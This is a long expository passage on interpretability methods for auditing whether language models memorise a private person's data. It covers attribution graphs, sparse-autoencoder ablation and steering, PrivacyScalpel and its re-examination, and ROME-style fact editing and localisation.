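Such a graph can show how much of an answer comes from the question and how much from the name. A path from the word "sport" would lead to some sport for anybody, but only the path from Jordan's name leads to basketball. For Verhoeck's work email, a strong path from her surname in the prompt to the same letters in the address would suggest that the model was constructing the address from her name. A path from her name to the correct digits of her mobile number would be much more interesting, although the output tests would already have provided most of the evidence that the model had memorised the number.

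### Known and unknown names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case study, which used the made-up name Michael Batkin, resembles what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a private person. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked about his sport in a chat, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could not find a sports figure of that name.

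The graph for the start of the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activated this group directly, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further increased the group's activation. These also seem to be active by default, because the name's separate tokens and a general feature for first names were enough to activate them. Sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the refusal pathway was stronger.

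When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for him activated other features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers turned on the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

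The researchers expected that activating the unfamiliar-name features would make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, but it did not. They also had to push features far beyond their normal values to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can fail for real people. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it declined without any suppression.

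A question about Verhoeck would probably get the same refusal as the one about Batson. This would indicate that her name had not suppressed the default refusal, but the model might still have memorised her mobile number. An auditor could try to bypass the refusal by activating the known-answer features, but when the researchers did this for Batson, the model made up an answer. The auditor would therefore need to check any answer about Verhoeck obtained this way against her real details and against answers for invented names.

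### Entity-recognition features in other models

Anthropic's findings agree with earlier work on models that anyone can download. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features that distinguish known from unknown entities. They asked the models about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

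They then calculated how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature's known-entity score was its rate on known names minus its rate on unknown ones. To find a feature that worked across all four types of entity, they took each feature's lowest score among the types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They chose an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

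These features also affected the output. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the direction of the unknown-entity feature to its activations. The model refused almost every time. Ten randomly chosen features, used as controls, did not have this effect. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

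Attention is part of the explanation. When a model answers a question about a well-known entity, some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) move information about the entity from the last token of its name to the position where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had information about the entity. The feature can therefore interfere with retrieving a fact as well as with the decision to answer.

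The definition of "known" is a problem for private people. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right. That is a reasonable way to get two clearly different groups, but if a model had memorised only Verhoeck's mobile number, she would be in neither group. Her name might not activate the known-entity feature at all. If it did, the feature would not show which facts the model had memorised, since it is also active for basketball players and submarine songs.

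### Familiarity, facts and truth

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and factual accuracy on the same names in four Polish models. For each of four subjects, the study used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. Before a model answered, the study measured how concentrated the model's activity was in a few neurons. In all four models, the better of two such measures ranked a famous name above an invented one in at least 95% of comparisons.

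The models' answers about the 42 famous athletes were much less reliable:

| Size of model (billions of weights) | Athletes with five fully correct answers out of five | Athletes who passed a more lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 | 19 | 33 |

The strict figures are somewhat too low because some answers were cut short, but the lenient test, which tolerated omissions, shows the same pattern. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Unfamiliar names did not make the models cautious. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once.

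The measure also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so it did more than detect names Brzezinka had invented. For Verhoeck, comparing obscure real names with invented ones would be more useful. If her name scored higher than hundreds of similar invented names, that would be some evidence that the model had learned something about the name, though perhaps from other people called Verhoeck.

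A false statement about a famous person can be especially hard to recognise from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If a false answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as an associated hallucination. There were 1,406 of these, 7,381 other false answers and 3,506 correct ones.

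One of the paper's examples is Barack Obama, whose name often appears with Chicago. A model may use this association to give Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. The paper also gives "studied in Chicago" as a correct use of the association, but Obama taught law there and studied elsewhere.

Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. Error-detection methods ranked the two correctly in only 48% to 69% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For the other false answers, the figure was 86% to 93%. Attention mattered for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, as expected, because the researchers had sorted the answers by blocking it. But disturbing the activations on the name, or on the last token of the prompt, also had similar effects on both.

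The kind of error to expect depends on how famous the subject is. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of answers were false and not strongly associated with the name, and 1% were false but strongly associated with it. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%. A false answer about Verhoeck is therefore likely to be a guess that barely depends on her name, whereas one about Donald Trump may follow a strong association and produce a convincing graph.

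Other features may indicate uncertainty about an answer rather than familiarity with a name. Ferrando and colleagues found one such feature in a chat version of Gemma. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 73 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. The feature could help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but it is too unreliable to show whether a particular answer is true.

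### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model computed. If the same rate held for questions about a private person, an auditor who traced eight answers could expect to gain such insight into about two.

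Several gaps contribute to this:

- The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes stand for what it missed, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. In one graph of a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. A rare name with no feature of its own could cause the same problem.
- The replacement may work differently from the original. When the researchers disturbed both in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.
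- The graphs normally show only active features. To find the suppressed "can't answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the researchers needed the Batkin prompt for comparison.

Frozen attention may be the most serious gap for personal data. A graph can show that information moved from a name to the answer, but not why attention moved it. In one multiple-choice example, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "B", but not how the model had recognised the right option. The Gemma experiments show that recalling a fact about a person also depends on attention.

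In July 2025, an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break attention down into interactions between features. The research group OpenMOSS has since built replacement models with interpretable attention, and Neuronpedia can now draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Outsiders can also build graphs for other open models with libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026). A research overview on Neuronpedia reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also found useful structure, along with signs that transcoders may break a computation down differently than the model does.

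Finding the nodes that matter for one fact is still laborious. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) find them by editing a model's weights so that, for example, it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then comparing the graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. In tests with 500 edits to Gemma 2 2B, about 94% of the features in the graph for the new answer had not been active before the edit. After they discounted changes no larger than those on related prompts about unedited facts, 14% remained.

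They then tested groups of selected features in the original model, using 24 edits. The groups promoted the new answer better than equally large groups chosen by their influence in an ordinary graph, but they were no better, and sometimes worse, at suppressing the old answer. An auditor would mostly want to find the features behind the old answer, because the model learned that answer in training. Single features rarely changed the answer much, so even a successful trace is unlikely to end at one feature that holds a person's data.

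The edit also made the transcoder less reliable on the changed fact, because the transcoder was trained on the unedited model. The method requires an auditor to know which fact to change, so it could help explain how a model arrives at Verhoeck's profession, but it would not reveal an unexpected fact about her.

### One graph for one prompt

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token after one prompt. The active features, the error nodes and the frozen attention pattern all come from that run and may differ if the wording changes. In the Kobe Bryant example, California had a large effect on the answer about a state capital and little effect on the answer about a rival team. Someone who traced only the rival-team question would have had no reason to list California among the model's associations with Bryant.

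An auditor could not assume that a graph for an English question about Verhoeck also explained the answer to a Dutch one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how models name the recipient of a gift in prompts in several languages. The models used some of the same components in every language, but the signals between those components differed from one language to another. Lindsey and colleagues did find some features in Haiku that worked across languages.

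A fairly thorough audit might cover 50 attributes, each with six wordings in two languages, which makes 600 prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher usually understands the overall picture of a successful graph within one or two hours, so 600 graphs would take 600 to 1,200 hours, not counting follow-up tests. Longer answers would take longer to trace because each token has its own graph. A telephone number usually consists of several tokens, and the later graphs would include the digits the model had already produced.

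Even then, the auditor would have explained only the answers to those 600 prompts. If none of the prompts produced Verhoeck's mobile number, the graphs could not show whether another prompt would. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a safety audit that finds no problem would be only slight evidence that none exists, because the method could easily have missed it.

An auditor might get around the limit by examining the weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt. The direct weight from one transcoder feature to another is the dot product of the first feature's output directions, summed over the layers in between, with the second feature's input direction. In principle, the auditor could start from a person feature and list everything it connects to.

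Most features have some connection to one another, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on a large collection of text. The adjusted list is easier to interpret, but it depends on that text. Verhoeck's name might not occur in it. If the researchers added her web pages, two features could be active together because the pages mention both things, whether or not the model had memorised the connection. The method also handles suppression poorly, and suppression is the difference between the Jordan and Batkin prompts.

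Ameisen and colleagues found most of these prompt-independent connections hard to understand. They had much more success with sums of two numbers below 100, where they could run all 10,000 possible problems through the model and look only at the features involved. There is no complete list like this for the questions someone might ask about a person.

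## Testing whether a feature carries the personal data

To show that a feature carries Tamsin Verhoeck's mobile number, an auditor has to change the feature and see what happens to the number. The auditor can ablate the feature, which means setting it to zero, and measure the effect that attribution only estimates. The auditor can also steer the model by holding the feature at a chosen value, often far above its normal maximum, and look at what the model then writes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's steering demonstrations. Asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, Claude answered "Walk". With a feature for transit infrastructure held at five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

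Both edits follow the same formula:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ) × dᵢ

- x is the original activation and x′ is the edited one.
- fᵢ is the feature's current value and dᵢ is its direction.
- v is the new value, which is zero for ablation.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use an equivalent procedure, which keeps the reconstruction residual. Other studies discard the residual, which can change the output even when no feature is edited.

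Ablation can leave part of a concept behind. In the toy example of the Belgian clinic, the model added medicine at a strength of 5, but the encoder measured only 3.6. Setting the medicine feature to zero removes 3.6, and the other 1.4 stays in the residual. So if ablating a feature does not suppress a telephone number, that is only weak evidence that the feature played no part in producing it.

### What a convincing result looks like

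Suppose output tests have shown that a model memorised Verhoeck's number and gives it a probability of 1% after her name. An auditor ablates a feature, and the probability falls to 0.01%. The drop alone is weak evidence that the feature carries the number, because almost any large disturbance of the activations can make a particular sequence of digits less likely. The auditor also needs to check what else the ablation made worse, and whether the probability falls as much when a control direction, chosen at random or because it is unrelated, is changed by the same amount.

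| What else gets worse | Effect of a control direction on her number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | The feature helps the model produce her number |
| Other people's numbers | None | The feature is for telephone numbers in general |
| Unrelated tasks | About the same | The edit damages the model |

Even the best of these results would not show that the feature contains the digits, because a feature that only helps the model recognise Verhoeck's name could have the same effect. The model has to recognise her before it can recall anything about her. Steering, which here means raising the feature on a prompt that does not mention her, is a more demanding test. If the model then wrote her number, it would have to store the number somewhere and link it to that feature, but the digits could still come from the weights of later layers.

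A negative result is also hard to interpret, because several features may have the same effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions are close to that of a concept classifier tend to steer the model about equally well. If an auditor removes only one of them, the model may still use the others to produce the answer.

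### PrivacyScalpel

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025) used ablation and steering to stop models from outputting email addresses. They fine-tuned two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, on the Enron emails. They combined 3,300 names with four templates, such as "The email address of [NAME] is", and counted how often a model completed the prompt with the correct address. Gemma did so for 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts.

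Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer. For each layer of Gemma, they trained a classifier to tell text with an email address from text without one. Layer 9 was the best, with 94.7% accuracy, although even the worst layer reached 91.5%.
2. Train a dictionary on that layer. They used a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero. It had 65,536 features, and k was 512.
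3. Choose features. They ran 1,538 Enron passages through the model and ranked the features by how active they were on the email addresses.
4. Intervene while the model writes. They either set the top features to zero or steered the activation away from a direction associated with email addresses.

To measure the cost, they averaged the model's scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics.

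| Intervention on Gemma 2 2B | Prompts that leaked the address | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 |
| 100 features ablated | 3.72% | 58.54 |
| 1,000 features ablated | 0.03% | 58.25 |
| 2,000 features ablated | 0.01% | 58.05 |
| Strong steering, top features only | 0.00% | 58.19 |

In Llama 2, ablating 2,000 features cut leakage from 2.92% to zero and lowered the average score from 65.77 to 64.60.

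This looks very good as a defence, but it is much weaker evidence about where a model holds any one person's address. The researchers kept the test addresses separate from those they used to develop the method, so they chose the features using other people's addresses. Even when they used only 1% of the passages, or about 15, to choose the features, ablating 1,000 features reduced leakage to 0.05%. Features chosen from so few examples, none of them in the test, probably represent email addresses in general. This result matches the second row of the table above.

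Frikha and colleagues also argue that features are better targets than neurons, because zeroing 2,000 numbers of the raw activation lowered the score to 55.40. This comparison is biased against neurons, because an activation in Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 numbers and they zeroed 87% of them.

The study has no control direction, which matters because disturbing the model may reduce leakage by itself. When the researchers passed the activations at layer 20 through a dictionary without removing any features, leakage fell from 5.15% to 3.27%. They take this as a sign that information about email addresses is less prominent in later layers. But discarding the part of the activations that the dictionary could not reconstruct may have disturbed the model enough to cause errors in some addresses, and an address with one wrong character no longer counts as leaked. At layer 9, the same test left leakage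 unchanged.

Some of the leaks may also have been guesses. Each prompt contained the person's full name, which can give away most of the address.

### The re-examination by Lee and colleagues

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such interventions do more than disturb the model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on synthetic clinical notes, each ending with an invented patient's name, patient ID, telephone number and email address.

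The researchers trained dictionaries at three layers of each model, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. With three models and four kinds of data, this gave 36 combinations. For each combination, they suppressed features that were strongly active near the item, using the records of ten patients. They kept the feature whose suppression most lowered the log-probability of the correct items, then tested it on 50 other patients using nine prompt formats, including one in Korean.

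The intervention was:

x′ = x + α × fᵢ × dᵢ, with α = −2

A value of −1 would remove the feature's contribution exactly, while −2 reverses it, leaving a contribution of the same size in the opposite direction. Where the feature is inactive, fᵢ is zero, so the edit changes nothing.

The control replaced only the direction:

x′ = x + α × m × r, with m = fᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖

Here r is a random direction of length 1, and m makes the edit the same size as the real one at every token. If the medicine feature from the toy dictionary has a value of 5, both edits move the activation by 10 units.

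A random direction may push the activation somewhere it never normally goes, and so do unusual damage. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second control for four of the combinations, all involving names. They replaced r with the directions of 20 other working features from the same dictionary.

They also measured how far the correct tokens fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens:

b = log₂(rank₁) + log₂(rank₂) + … + log₂(rankₖ)

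The most probable token has rank 1 and adds 0 to the total. A token with rank 2 adds 1, and one with rank 8 adds 3. The total avoids a weakness of log-probability, which can fall even when every correct token still has rank 1 and a program that always picks the most probable token would output the whole item.

To pass, a combination had to meet all of these conditions:

- The average log-probability per token falls by at least 0.3, which means that a typical token becomes about a quarter less probable.
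- The rank measure b rises by at least 1.
- Both changes are at least five times as large as those from the random direction.

Of the 36 combinations, 17 looked successful by log-probability alone, but only one passed every test. The result does not depend much on the cut-off, since three would have passed if the test had required only twice the random effect. In 13 of the 17 apparent successes, the random direction also lowered the log-probability by at least 0.3, so a researcher using only that measure could have reported successful suppression after editing the model in a random direction.

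### Two ways to fail and one success

The four combinations with both controls show how different the cases are. The middle columns give the change in log-probability.

| Names in | Chosen feature | Average of 20 other features | Other features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
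| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

At layer 20 of Gemma, a random direction had a larger effect than the chosen feature for all 50 patients, and so did each of the 20 other features. The chosen feature had looked effective only because the layer was sensitive to any edit of that size.

At three of the nine layers studied, the search picked the same feature for all four kinds of data, and none of those combinations passed. At layer 8 of Llama, one feature was about equally active for names, IDs, telephone numbers and email addresses, but suppressing it affected names more than twice as strongly as the rest. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the feature was not just a marker for personal data. That evidence is weak because the random direction also affected names most at the other two layers, so names may simply be easier to disturb. Either way, a feature picked for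 a patient's name, ID, telephone number and email address is a poor candidate for the place where any one of them is stored.

Only the combination of names and layer 16 of Llama passed. The chosen feature had about 2,000 times the effect of the random direction, and the effect held in all nine prompt formats. The model also kept its other abilities, with accuracy rising by a point or less on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, two medical and one general. In the same kind of test, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points for Qwen at layer 18 and Gemma at layer 20.

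This effect is real and specific, and it shows that the criteria can be met. But it is not evidence that the feature stored anybody's name, because the model could not have memorised these patients from the fine-tuning notes. Lee and colleagues checked that no name, patient ID, telephone number or email address in the test records also appeared in those notes. The feature most likely helps Llama write patients' names in general.

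The same fact limits how well the other 35 combinations test for memorised data. But it strengthens the criticism of log-probability, because the measure indicated successful suppression of items the models had not been trained on.

### The mediation study

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing features by log-probability and then judging them by the same measure is circular. They therefore ran another experiment using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. For each of the 36 combinations, they took the five features most often active on the token just before the item. They tested each of these 180 candidates 50 times, for a total of 9,000 runs.

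Every test used two versions of a text, one with the original item and one with a different value of the same kind. The measures were:

total effect = L(original text) − L(altered text)

remaining effect = L(original text, feature ablated) − L(altered text)

L is the log-probability of the original item. The researchers take a large positive total effect as a sign that the model memorised the item.

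| Total effect | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | +2.58 | +3.56 | +2.47 |
| Name | +0.61 | −0.28 | −0.60 |
| Patient ID | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Telephone number | −0.04 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

On this reading, all three models memorised email addresses but largely failed to memorise telephone numbers and patient IDs. Memorisation may not be the reason for this clear contrast. The program that generated the records built each email address from the patient's name, and the name comes first in the training format, so a model could prefer the right address just because it matches the name. The name gives no such hint about a telephone number. If the pairs came from the same records as the main test, the models had never seen these addresses in fine-tuning.

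The negative values are another reason for caution. They mean that the model gave the substitute a higher probability, perhaps because it was a more common name. Such differences between names could also produce the smaller positive values.

Next, the researchers ablated each candidate and compared the remaining effect with what remained after an equally large change in a random direction. They left out 30 candidates for which the total effect was close to zero. They counted 146 of the other 150 as indistinguishable from random, because the effect remaining after ablation was between half and twice the effect remaining after the random change. The four exceptions all concerned names in Gemma, where ablating a candidate removed about a third of the total effect on average and the random change removed none.

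The test is less sensitive than the figure of 146 suggests. For email addresses in Gemma, the total effect was 2.58. On average, 2.50 remained after ablating a candidate and 2.57 after the random change. The candidates therefore removed about 3% of the effect and the random change almost none, but the ratio of 0.97 counts as indistinguishable. A feature that removed 40% of the effect would also have counted as indistinguishable. The study does show that no single candidate accounted for most of a model's preference for the correct email address.

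None of the features chosen by activity were also chosen by log-probability in any of the 36 combinations. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding plausible candidate features. They propose tracing the parts of the model that cause a leak before testing any features.

### What this refutes

The study shows that a fall in log-probability does not prove that a feature is specific to personal data. It does not refute the claim by Frikha and colleagues that PrivacyScalpel stopped the leaks. They removed up to 5,000 features at once, chose them by activity, and counted the email addresses that the model wrote. Lee's team changed one feature at a time and did not try to extract any data. PrivacyScalpel also barely lowered the benchmark scores, which is evidence against general damage to the model, but multiple-choice questions would not reveal whether the model had lost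 the ability to write any email address at all.

The study has other limits, most of which Lee and colleagues list. The notes came from templates and lack the variety of real medical records. The models had eight or nine billion weights, and every dictionary had eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, with 32 active per token. A larger dictionary might separate the four kinds of data that shared one feature. A test that changes only one feature would also miss an item spread over several. The researchers describe their results as a limitation of the evaluation framework "rather than of SAEs themselves".

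### Dictionaries compared with random ones

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries contain much that the model learned. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, had a language model describe the features, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained weights were similar.

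In the random models, a typical feature was active on one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A feature for one token is easy to describe, which helps explain why the two kinds of model scored similarly. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automatic labelling. The finding therefore gives more reason to doubt the score than to doubt every feature.

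Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. In their most successful version, every feature direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The results were close to those of ordinary dictionaries:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Nearly random directions |
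|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is closest to ablation. It replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. If nearly random directions work as well as learned ones, a successful edit does not show that the dictionary found the model's own concepts.

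Training can still change a "nearly random" direction substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point, which is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score on the editing test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

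Their experiment with artificial activations may matter more for private people. They mixed 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active per token, recovered 43%. Both privacy studies used that type. A dictionary can thus rebuild activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the rare features, which agrees with the frequency rule from the Claude dictionaries.

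### Whether features can control the output

The debate about steering followed a similar course. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model write about a given concept, and sparse autoencoders did badly. In the figures that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reproduces for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features scored 0.19 out of 2, LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning) scored 0.60, and prompting scored 1.08.

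Arad and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of features. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly promote certain words in the output, and few do both. One feature was active on the word "primary", but steering with it only made the model repeat "school". Another promoted "hair" and produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Keeping only features with a clear effect on the output raised the score to 0.55, while keeping random subsets of the same size did not help.

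This is useful to someone who can choose any features that steer well. An auditor looking for Verhoeck's data must use the features that respond to her, and those may have hardly any effect on the output. This distinction may also explain why the two selection methods in the study by Lee and colleagues never agreed, since one selected features by their activity and the other by their effect on the output.

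Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, then used those features for steering. For several subjects, the results came close to LoRA, though not to prompting. Their method suits popular topics, because they dropped any tag with fewer than 50 posts. Verhoeck, with about forty web pages, would have fallen below that threshold. They also call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

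Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's work with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 and could extract and steer features. However, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. A demonstration with one prompt and one strength is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the researchers tried many settings before finding one that worked.

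### A checklist for claims about stored data

Someone who reads that a feature stores a person's data can ask:

1. Did the researchers first extract the item from the model, with a prompt that does not give it away?
2. Did they choose the feature on different prompts from the ones they used to test it?
3. After ablation, does the item fall in rank as well as in log-probability, and does it stay absent over many sampled answers?
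4. Do at least 20 other directions from the same dictionary, changed by the same amount, fail to do this?
5. Can the model still produce the same kind of data about other people?
6. Do its scores on unrelated tasks hold up?
7. Does the effect survive a change of wording, language and strength?

The fifth question is the easiest to overlook. Neither privacy study reports a test in which one person's data disappears and another's remains. Without such a test, researchers can mistake a feature for email addresses in general for a record of one person's address.

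## Looking for memorised data in the weights

Ablating a feature changes a model's activations during one run but leaves its weights unchanged. The activations are gone when the run ends, so if a model has memorised Tamsin Verhoeck's mobile number, the number must be stored in the weights. Finding where it is stored therefore means searching the weights, which is a separate task from looking for features.

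The weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can learn what they do only by running the model or changing some of them.

### Causal tracing and fact editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the best-known method, causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

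1. Run the prompt normally and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the landmark's name. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its saved value. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carried information the answer needed.

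The third step is repeated for every token and layer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the MLPs, whose contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

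Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. But causal tracing only identifies activations, so they also tried changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. The numbers that enter the matrix on the last token of "Space Needle" are the key k, and the numbers that come out are the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method computes a value v that makes the model output "Paris" and then changes the matrix:

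W′ = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a table of statistics about other keys, collected from Wikipedia text. It helps limit the damage to other facts. After the change, W′k is exactly v.

For example, a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns every key unchanged. If C is left out, editing the matrix so that the key (0.6, 0.8) returns (1, 0) changes all four weights, and the rows become (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36). A key at right angles to the edited one, such as (0.8, −0.6), still returns itself, but the key (1, 0) now returns (1.24, −0.48). In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding matrix has about ten million weights, and an edit to one fact generally changes nearly all of them.

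Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 facts, and the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B and found much lower scores when the same fact was stated in reverse or with synonyms. It concludes that ROME changes only the exact association between particular tokens. An edit to what the model outputs after "Tamsin Verhoeck" might therefore not change its answer when it is given her number and asked whose it is.

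### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Changing a fact by editing a layer does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that how well an edit works does not depend on whether localisation methods pointed to the place edited. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, report that Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about deleting knowledge.

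ROME's formula helps explain how this can happen. It adds whatever is needed to get the new answer, even if the old answer comes from another layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit at one layer could succeed whether or not the original fact was there. A successful edit to Verhoeck's number would therefore give an auditor evidence that the layer can control the output, but only weak evidence that the number was stored there.

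### Finding planted and memorised text

To test localisation directly, researchers need to know beforehand where a model stores the memorised data. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after their models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small share of the MLP neurons in a fresh copy of a model and trained only the weights that carry those neurons' output until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked whether five localisation methods could find the chosen neurons.

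Hard Concrete, one of the two best methods, scales each neuron by a number between 0 and 1. Without changing the weights, it adjusts these numbers so that the model can still reproduce the sentence using as few neurons as possible. When the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and the method selected that many, 46% to 56% of its selections were correct, depending on the model, compared with 0.1% for random selection. When it selected five times as many, it found 68% to 94% of the neurons that held the sentence, but more than four fifths of its selections were wrong.

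This is impressive, although the task is easier than finding naturally memorised text. The researchers froze all but the chosen weights, so everything the model learned about the sentence had to be in those weights, whereas ordinary training can change every weight.

Chang and colleagues therefore also tested passages that models memorised in their original training. Nobody knows the correct neurons for these passages, so they switched off the neurons a method had found and measured what share of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

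| Model | Target passage, neurons found by Hard Concrete | Other memorised passages, same neurons | Target passage, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | −57.1 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −53.2 | −10.5 | −0.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −57.7 | −14.7 | −0.2 |

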